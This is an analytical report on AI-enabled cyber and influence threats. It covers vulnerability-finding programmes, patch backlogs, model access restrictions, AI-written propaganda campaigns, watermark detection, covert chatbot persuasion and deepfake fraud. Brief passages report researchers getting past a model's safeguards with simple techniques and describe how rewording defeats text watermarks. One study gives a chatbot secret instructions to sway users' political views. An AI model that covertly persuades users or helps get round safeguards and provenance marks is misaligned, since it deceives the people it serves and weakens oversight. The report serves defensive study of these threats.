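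These counts are accurate, but VulnCheck makes the programme look worse than it is. Maintainers have never seen 87% of the 37,966 findings, so they could hardly have been expected to fix them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, only 217 of which are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard figure was 421 when VulnCheck wrote its September article, so maintainers had released about 208 more patches by November, not 15. VulnCheck also reads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that two of Anthropic's own findings were the same bug, which is still a nuisance for a maintainer who receives both reports.

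Neither count includes the flaws that partners fix in their own products. One Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to devtake. Anthropic said in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual. These companies employ people to fix their software and seem to have kept up much better than the open-source projects.

VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the findings are harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside security firms were real, but the firms have reviewed only 17% of all findings. The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. In November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 25 that had been assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were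 low-severity. Curl is a poor guide to other software because people have examined it closely for years. Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects can also send reports that no human has reviewed.

Claude also exaggerates how serious the flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By May, outside firms had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them, according to Anthropic figures quoted by longform.social. A maintainer who receives ten reports marked urgent may have only five or six urgent problems, but has to read all ten to find out which.

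### Finding, fixing and installing

Defenders can now find possible software flaws faster than they can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026 on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities. By 8 October the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". At that rate of about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years.

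Anthropic responded with a free scanner that sends findings directly to projects that ask for them. This removes the queue at Anthropic, but maintainers then have to check the findings, and they were already behind on fixes. By November they had 4,458 reported flaws without a patch. At the average rate of patching since May, clearing them would take almost four years even if Claude found nothing more. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong and some flaws aren't worth fixing, and models can now help write patches. Still, Anthropic had committed up to 25 times as much money to running the model as to open-source groups, which looks like the wrong proportion when the projects are short of people.

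A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Anthropic doesn't count installations, so the best figures come from elsewhere. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Verizon traced 31% of breaches to exploited flaws and found that the median time to patch had grown by 11 days. Its data are from 2025, so patching was already slowing before Mythos Preview existed.

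An organisation that installs a patch three months late may also be in more danger during those months than before the patch was released, when perhaps no attacker knew about the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what a patch fixed, and Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among the methods of the criminals it banned.

The number of patches to install is growing quickly. The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, limited its analysis to 21 major software organisations to exclude unreliable submissions. It also thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, but warns there may be other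 causes.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. If writing exploits had been attackers' main difficulty, one would expect the share to have risen as well. Defenders can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, so they can't ignore the patches for the rest, but a list of flaws already under attack is a good place to start.

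VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws that it credits to Anthropic, one of them in the publishing software Ghost. It took this as evidence against the claim that Mythos had found dangerous flaws. The expected number at the usual rate is about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time, so the difference is suggestive at most. A successful programme would also produce a low number, because it aimed to fix flaws before attackers learned of them.

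### Thirty days to fix a flaw

People who find a software flaw usually give the maintainer a fixed period to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company says that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it is seeing more rediscoveries. Garrity had already found 18 cases in which the maintainer patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

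Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone else has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month. The chance over three months is 14%, which may be an acceptable risk for giving the maintainer time. If the monthly chance rises to 30%, the three-month chance is 66%, and keeping the flaw secret protects users much less. But publishing an unpatched flaw raises the chance to 100%. A shorter deadline helps only if it makes maintainers work faster, which volunteers with a backlog may not be able to do. Anthropic hasn't always kept to the longer deadline either. In November it still had unpublished reports of serious flaws that were more than 90 days old, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days.

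Anthropic promises more time for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure. It will also keep sending guidance with each report, and a patch where it can.

### How long the restriction lasted

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, had described the reasoning behind a programme like Glasswing before Mythos existed. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that the best model at any time is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching a given level of ability then falls fast. Permanently keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands would therefore require controlling more people and computers each year. She thinks such controls would fail and would damage freedom. She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang,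 which proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards.

Toner's alternative is the *adaptation buffer*, the period between when a leading model gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She supports lengthening the buffer, including by keeping new models private for a while, and improving forecasts so that preparation can start sooner. She rejects access control as a permanent solution, and warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances quickly or if critical infrastructure proves very hard to secure.

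The buffer for Mythos Preview lasted about five months. The Chinese company Zhipu held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and had published them by early September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, Zhipu's competitor, but the exploit results fit what governments had measured in the previous model, GLM-5.2. AISI put that model four to seven months behind the most capable closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025,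 and the US government's CAISI (2026) found its hacking skills on par with those of a Claude model released four months earlier.

Five months was too short for the usual process of patching software. If Mythos Preview found a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, the maintainer took the full 90 days to release a patch, and users took another three months to install it, the flaw would have stayed open until early October, a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3. With a 30-day deadline, it would have closed in early August, but only if the maintainer met that deadline. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software still had no patch.

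More than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of a known attack is weak evidence, because when attackers run a model privately, no provider has logs that could reveal the attack. Britain's NCSC has seen a rise in AI-agent attacks since September, which is consistent with the release date, but it didn't name the models.

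### Longer delays or faster repair

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the models' abilities. Evidence from patching so far supports this. In under two years, models became about four times as good at a test of finding flaws, while organisations were taking longer to install fixes. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that security experts also consider repair the bottleneck.

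*Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), an opinion piece in CyberScoop, argues that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but only a government can build a long-term defence. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, doubts that defenders can keep winning by outperforming attackers at the same contest, and says that this approach has a limit that AI may bring closer. This matters most for the owners of power stations and waterworks, who may be unable to patch a control system for years. They can still separate it from the office network and make sure that operators can run the plant by hand.

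People who want to keep restricting access have a good reply, which is that resilience is slow for the same reason that patching is slow. If organisations change slowly, they need more time, and a restriction provides it. How much that helps depends on how long the repair takes. As a rough model, suppose that repairs happen at random moments and take $T$ months on average. The share of flaws closed during a buffer of $B$ months is then

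$$1 - e^{-B/T}$$

| Invented case | Average repair time | Closed in 5 months | Closed in 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run software company | 3 months | 81% | 96% |
| Typical organisation | 6 months | 57% | 81% |
| Industrial plant | 36 months | 13% | 24% |

Only the ratio of the buffer $B$ to the repair time $T$ matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the buffer. One company can't double the buffer while others keep publishing models. Halving the repair time takes work by thousands of organisations, but each can act without waiting for the others.

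The bottom row weakens a common argument for restriction, that it remains necessary wherever repair is slow. A few more months make little difference to a plant that needs three years for repairs. Restriction would have to last for years to protect it, and Toner's point about falling costs applies fully over that period. A provider's limits most help the organisations in the middle row, which will make repairs if they get the time.

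Restriction also disadvantages defenders. Under the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, any assessment of a restriction has to include the honest users it shuts out. For the first two months, only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview, and most were big enough to have a security team. A hospital or a small software firm had to wait for its suppliers to patch their software, although Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects on everyone's behalf.

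### No hacking found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says that attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It gives the safeguards on those two models as a reason. The attackers included the spies of GTG-20006 and criminals who stole data from thousands of companies, so a lack of capable attackers does not explain why it found none there.

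The claim covers less time than it appears to. Mythos Preview was released in April to a few dozen known organisations with a great deal to lose, and the general public had Fable for less than three of the nine months. An attacker who behaved like an ordinary security tester could also have gone undetected.

How Anthropic labels its records is a more awkward problem. If Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Opus 4.8, an attacker could choose Fable, ask for an exploit and appear in Anthropic's logs as a user of Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it classifies such cases. The safeguard would still have partly worked, because the attacker got help from the weaker model. But "no misuse found on Fable" would partly reflect how the requests were routed, and an outsider couldn't tell how many people had tried to misuse Fable.

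The statement is evidence against one fear about Glasswing, that access would quickly leak from the partners to criminals, and so is GTG-50020's failure to reach an unreleased Claude model. The statement is much weaker evidence that the restriction reduced the number of attacks, since attackers did serious damage over the same months with models anyone could buy.

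## AI-written influence operations and content provenance

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. It may consist of a thousand fake social media accounts, an invented newspaper, or a think tank that is little more than a website. The operators don't have to break into anything, so software patches like those from Project Glasswing don't stop them. They need readers and material to publish, and AI makes the material easy to produce. Marking AI-made content couldn't help against the intrusions, but it might help here, because an influence operation depends on readers not knowing where its material comes from.

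### Stages without a break-in

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) adapted the kill chain to propaganda written by language models. They reasoned that somebody must build a capable model, and the propagandist must then get access to it, distribute its text, and influence readers. Someone could intervene at any of these four stages.

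| Stage | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|
| Model construction | Models that keep closer to facts, training data that leaves a detectable trace, controls on AI hardware |
| Model access | Stricter usage rules, norms about releasing models |
| Dissemination | Cooperation between platforms and AI companies, proof that a person is behind an account, provenance standards |
| Belief formation | Media literacy campaigns, AI tools that help readers |

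Goldstein and colleagues offered these as illustrations and endorsed none of them.

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) presents the Online Operations Kill Chain, which is meant to describe hacking, fraud, harassment and propaganda in the same terms. Nimmo and Hutchins worked on threats at Meta, and Hutchins had co-written the 2011 paper on the intrusion kill chain. The ten phases are acquiring assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platforms' defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets, and enabling longevity, which means surviving a takedown.

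The list starts earlier than the 2011 version because someone who wants to research targets on social media usually needs an internet address, an email account and a profile first. A platform may be able to spot those. Indiscriminate engagement is posting without any effort to reach a particular audience, as when a Russian operation put a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Targeted engagement includes adverts, replies to chosen people and articles offered to real newspapers.

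One mitigation can break an intrusion chain, but these ten phases are modular. An operation can skip several of them, and breaking one link may disrupt only part of it. There is no moment of breach for anyone to log, and the people affected may never find out. The harm is also a matter of degree:

$$\text{influence} = \text{posts} \times \text{views per post} \times \text{average change of opinion per view}$$

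Influence operations don't succeed or fail at a definite point, so nobody can calculate an interruption rate for them as one can for ransomware. A platform that deletes half of an operation's accounts could remove 1% of the operation's views or 99%, depending on how many views those accounts had.

### Two campaigns, stage by stage

Anthropic traced an operation it calls GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency apparently worked for paying customers, since its output took different political sides in different places. Claude wrote articles from scratch or rewrote real journalists' work with a political slant for about 70 invented news sites. The last column of the table is inferred from what the operators did.

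| Phase | What the operators did | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, set up about 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 others to comment | Registrars, the hosting company, X |
| Disguising assets | Invented reporters, used AI-generated profile photos | X, readers who looked up a byline |
| Gathering information | Collected genuine news stories to rewrite | Anthropic |
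| Coordinating and planning | Used one template for the articles, published near-identical stories within three minutes | Anthropic, outside researchers |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Published on their own sites, promoted the articles from their own accounts | X, outside researchers |
| Targeted engagement | Slanted stories for each country, wrote to rank well in search engines | Anthropic, search companies |
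| Other four phases | Nothing reported | – |

The operation used Claude mostly in the middle of the chain, but its weak point was at the start. All the sites ran from a single deployment on shared servers, which let investigators connect 70 apparently independent newsrooms to one account. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so others could search for it.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified had little visible engagement. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before it could build an audience, but this may overstate the ban's effect. The sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December onwards, so the network probably had at least three months to find readers.

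The other campaign went ahead without ChatGPT after the model refused to help with it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also described a much wider effort that ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines.

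A refusal at the access stage therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The platforms did more damage at the dissemination stage, removing almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to its operators. OpenAI found some of the surviving material on X, YouTube, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. By late November, none of the YouTube videos it found had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI could not see posts the platforms had already deleted, so it may have underestimated the campaign's early reach.

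### Signatures, watermarks and records

Provenance has three main forms, and each fails in a different way. C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches signed metadata to a file. The camera or AI tool records what made the file and when, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes), and signs the whole record with a private key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up who owns the key. An editing program that supports C2PA adds a new record that refers to the old one.

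A provenance signature is hard to forge, but it is lost with the rest of a file's metadata when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the metadata while compressing an upload. Anthropic found influence operators removing metadata before they delivered their material. A missing signature doesn't show that a file is deceptive, because most legitimate files don't have one either. Even a valid signature only shows who signed the file, not whether the scene is genuine.

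An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture it is a faint pattern spread over the pixels, which can survive a screenshot or ordinary compression, although an attacker can try to erase it by running the picture through another model. In text it is a statistical bias. In one common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves at each word, and the model favours the half marked "green". Ordinary text contains about 50% green words. Suppose that watermarked text contains 70%. For a text of $T$ words, the detector calculates how far the count of green words $G$ lies above chance, in standard deviations:

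$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

| Text (70% green unless stated) | Words | Green words | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 400 | 280 | 8 |
| Same article, reworded until 55% are green | 400 | 220 | 2 |
| One short post | 36 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Fifty such posts together | 1,800 | 1,260 | 17 |

The unedited article is easy to identify because a score of 8 almost never occurs by chance, but rewording hides it. The short post is also hard to identify, because about one unmarked post in 70 would score as high. A platform that labelled posts on this evidence would wrongly label many innocent people's posts. Influence operations rely heavily on short posts. One operator in Kenya asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50. A platform could detect such a batch if it pooled the posts of suspicious accounts, so text watermarks are probably more useful to investigators than to readers.

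Providers can also record what their models produce and search for it online. Most of the evidence that links AI to this year's operations comes from such records. OpenAI linked a case it calls Fish Food to Rybar, a Russian network of social media channels. One prompt in that case produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly.

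As Goldstein and colleagues expected, language models make propaganda harder to discover for a platform that sees only the posts, because investigators often catch campaigns by their copied text and a model can write something new every time. The provider of a hosted model, however, has the original of every text. Light editing doesn't always prevent the provider from recognising it. OpenAI recognised an article on a Ghanaian news website even though someone had removed ChatGPT's long dashes, leaving garbled sentences. But only the provider can search its records, it usually does so after publication, and keeping a record of everyone's conversations seriously harms privacy. The records also don't cover models that run on the operator's own machines.

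A mark helps readers only if it gets through several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI-made pictures leave the tool with a mark, half of the marks survive the upload, platforms display half of those, and one viewer in four notices the label. Then only 5% of views of AI-made pictures come with a label that the viewer notices. Labels may also make unlabelled fakes look more trustworthy, if people come to expect labels on AI content.

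A platform could use provenance marks before any reader sees a post. Many of GTG-54002's commenting accounts had AI-generated profile photos, and Nimmo and Hutchins explain their method with a similar case. An investigator who notices that fake accounts combine an unusual email provider with AI-generated portraits can search for that combination and catch the next accounts before they post. A watermark in the portrait would make the search easier, but the portrait alone isn't enough to identify a fake account, since many honest people use AI portraits.

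Provenance is least helpful when AI made only a small part of the deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. People had written most of them, so the articles that made the institute look respectable would mostly have carried no AI mark.

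### Europe's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, European law has required providers of new generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

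People and companies that use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code of practice is voluntary, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says it generally requires several layers of marking, which makes sense because metadata is easily lost. Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

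Enforcement of the EU's requirement to mark AI content has barely started. The 凤凰网 article *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland's AI office opened on 28 October as the first complete national enforcement body in the EU. It adds that common technical standards for marking, and rules for making detectors work together, are still being prepared. Until those exist, a platform may need a separate detector for each provider's watermark.

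LKM Company would be a fair test of the law because it is in France. An agency that invents reporters is unlikely to label their articles honestly, so the labelling duty would help prosecutors bring a charge more than it would warn readers. The agency might also have a defence, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The provider's mark is better suited to warning readers because it doesn't depend on the propagandist's honesty. But the Act puts these duties on the companies that make and use AI systems, and doesn't require the social network that carries an article to look for the mark.

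### Eight weeks or one conversation

All of this matters only as far as propaganda changes minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the persuasion stage under conditions close to everyday use. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

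For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

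| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Median length of the sentences naming the policy | 54 words | 212 words |

Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. Their own figures suggest, however, that most of the gap between the covert and open conversations arises because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. The instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument about basic income by 51 percentage points, so incomplete exposure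 roughly halves the average effect. Among the people these arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the open conversation's.

Timing also favors the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it. In a side experiment, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect on opinions about basic income faded by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert result. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the open chatbot's purpose was obvious.

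The covert campaign made users more likely to rate the service as biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, around 0.12 standard deviations, but a company that argued harder to get a larger effect would probably lose more customers.

The experiment imitates a company that manipulates its own users. Safeguards on API access don't protect against this because the company controls them. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change politically. Fake social media accounts are worse placed to influence people than the covert chatbot because their readers don't know them, whereas the participants had used the chatbot for a month and often given it details from their previous AI service.

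The choice of topic makes the results a generous estimate of covert persuasion, because most Americans have no firm opinion on basic income and the researchers expect smaller effects in a polarised election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be persuasive. If about one user in 20 had the open conversation, the overall shift would be one point, which could decide a close vote.

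### The text or the audience

Operators can already produce more text than anyone reads. Investigators compare operations on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Category Four means the material has reached mainstream media. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believed it.

| Operation | What the AI made | Main channel | Category | Who acted |
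|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably Chinese | Comments and cartoons | X | One | OpenAI; X suspended linked accounts |
| GTG-54002, French agency | At least 8,913 articles | Its own websites and X | Two | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute, Russian | Promotional posts, channel logos | Telegram channels, mostly with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three | OpenAI |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian | Articles, Facebook posts | African news websites | Low Four | OpenAI; Meta removed Facebook pages |
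| GTG-04001, Russian | Scripts, articles, staff contracts | FM radio in the Central African Republic | Four | Anthropic, after a tip from outside investigators |

The entry on GTG-54002 describes an operation that produced a lot of content but had few if any readers, and OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another. "No Bell" did better with far fewer articles because real news websites published them, many under the name of a scholar who seems not to exist. GTG-04001 reached the public through a radio station that was broadcasting long before Claude could write its scripts. According to outside investigators, the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded the station in 2017.

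Fish Food offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since its six tweets came from the same prompt. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the AI writing. Six tweets are too few to establish a rule, but the other cases are consistent with this. Of the eight influence operations that Anthropic rated in September, only GTG-04001 was rated above Category Three.

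This sample is seriously flawed because it contains only operations that somebody discovered. A campaign that reached a large audience without arousing suspicion would not be in it. Companies also choose which cases to publish.

Displacement gives a stronger reason to concentrate on distribution, because an audience is harder to replace than a supply of text. A propagandist who loses access to one model can use another to write the same short comments almost equally well, but one who loses an account with 600,000 followers has to start again with an empty one. Operators do come back, though. Nimmo and Hutchins report that after a takedown, the Chinese network Spamouflage bought existing accounts, gave them the lost persona's name and picture, and announced "This is my new account". Buying an account with a real audience is a better way to recover from a takedown, and one of the "No Bell"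 pages, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5".

Limits on distribution have drawbacks too. A platform that deletes accounts too readily silences real people with unpopular opinions, and requiring proof that an account belongs to a person would threaten those who need anonymity. Platforms also have no control over what FM radio stations broadcast.

Providers can still help the platforms because they can see an operation while people are building it. OpenAI traced the whole Burke Institute from a few promotional posts. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its service led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. In these cases, the provider's information about the accounts and websites seems more valuable than its refusal to write another post.

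Conversation is the main exception. A person can answer only a few people at once, which limits one-to-one persuasion, and AI removes that limit. One operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. This combines the sustained exchange that worked in the experiment with a trust that no new account has. The operation sent a false news headline to only a little over 30 contacts, and even a shift of 21 points would change only about six minds among 30 people. But an operator who controlled many such accounts could hold thousands of these conversations at once, and if a provider refused to help, the operator couldn't easily replace the AI with staff.

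## Deepfake fraud and control at the point of payment

Fraudsters also use AI to hold long conversations with strangers, but they have to collect money at the end. The money passes through a bank or a card network, where someone other than the victim can still stop it. The best evidence for putting a safeguard at this stage comes from research on email spam done a decade before generative AI.

### Following spam to the bank

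In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software from email to delivery. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, identified the sellers behind them and attempted 120 purchases. One email advertising Viagra came from a network of hijacked computers. Its link led to a shop with a Russian web address and a server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the parcel came from India ten days later.

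For each stage, the researchers counted the spammer's alternatives and considered what a replacement would cost. They defined the damage from losing a resource as the cost of replacing it plus the sales lost in the meantime. They couldn't quantify all of this exactly, but the stages differed enormously.

| Stage | How concentrated it was | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
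| Hosting | One Romanian company hosted over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month |
| Seller's bank | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | Fees, days or weeks of delay, and lost deposits |
| Supplier of the goods | 13 suppliers, with little sharing between sellers | Probably low |

The choice of target should depend on how hard it is to switch to an alternative, as well as on how many alternatives there are. The Russian registrar is a weaker target than it looks, because a spammer who loses a domain can buy another for a dollar. A seller who loses a bank has to find another that accepts a business most banks refuse, and may also lose the share of past takings that the old bank held back to cover complaints.

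The 95% is a share of spam, not of sales. It is also based on the assumption that each seller used the same bank for all its sites, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied the effects of attacking the payment stage. Brand owners bought goods from the sellers to find out which bank took the money, then complained to the card networks, which could fine the bank. The researchers attempted 676 orders with 40 sellers over two years and recorded where each seller went after one of its merchant accounts, which shops use to take card payments, fell out of use.

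| What the seller did next | After 185 accounts with no complaint | After 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Used the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Used another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Made no further successful sale | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly led sellers to switch banks. The share that stopped selling was only three percentage points higher with complaints than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger among sellers of pirated software, where 6 of 16 accounts stopped compared with 8 of 44, but the sample was small.

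The stronger evidence for a collapse in the pirated software trade comes from what its members told each other. A large software company had pursued every seller and each new account they opened. One member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for its goods. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products.

Medicine sellers, whose trade was larger and more profitable, adapted. In 2010, close to 90% of their transactions carried the correct pharmacy code. Two years later, nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. Some sellers demanded photo identification to keep investigators out, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that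 attacking payments also limited paid services that knock websites offline.

A spammer can change servers without customers noticing, but customers have to cooperate with a change in payment method. Someone who wants cheap pills may give up when the shop asks for a Western Union transfer. A victim of deepfake fraud who believes the instruction to pay comes from the boss will probably pay however the boss asks, so the fraudster can change payment methods more easily than a spammer.

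### A fake meeting and a dating network

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The email led to a video conference about supposedly confidential transactions. Everyone else on the call was a fake that the fraudsters had made from YouTube footage of the real people, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the case without naming the firm.

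The police concluded that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. The fake finance chief gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters then sent more orders by instant message. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week. The transfers totalled about $25.6 million. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had put aside some early suspicions.

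Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. Most of the protections in the 2011 grid therefore had nothing to detect. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that someone with very little technical skill can use freely available tools to copy a voice, an image or even a video.

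Anthropic found a very different kind of fraud in 2026. GTG-15001, an app studio in China, ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised them as fully human. About three in four of the profiles were AI personas, and Claude wrote their messages. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for messages with coins they bought in the app.

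That is about 170,000 messages a day. At an invented rate of 800 messages a day per worker, the studio would have needed about 210 people to send that many. It did hire some people, whose profiles it mixed in with the personas. They made live video calls and followed users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. Even in 2026, this operation used people rather than deepfakes for live video, perhaps because people were cheap enough and more convincing.

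| Stage | Arup | Dating apps | What the fraudster could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the victim | A finance employee, and executives with videos online | People who install a dating app | Countless other firms and users |
| Making contact | Email and instant messages | A feed of profiles | A new address, or a new app that gets past the stores' review |
| Building trust | A recorded video meeting | AI personas, hired people | Another model or more staff |
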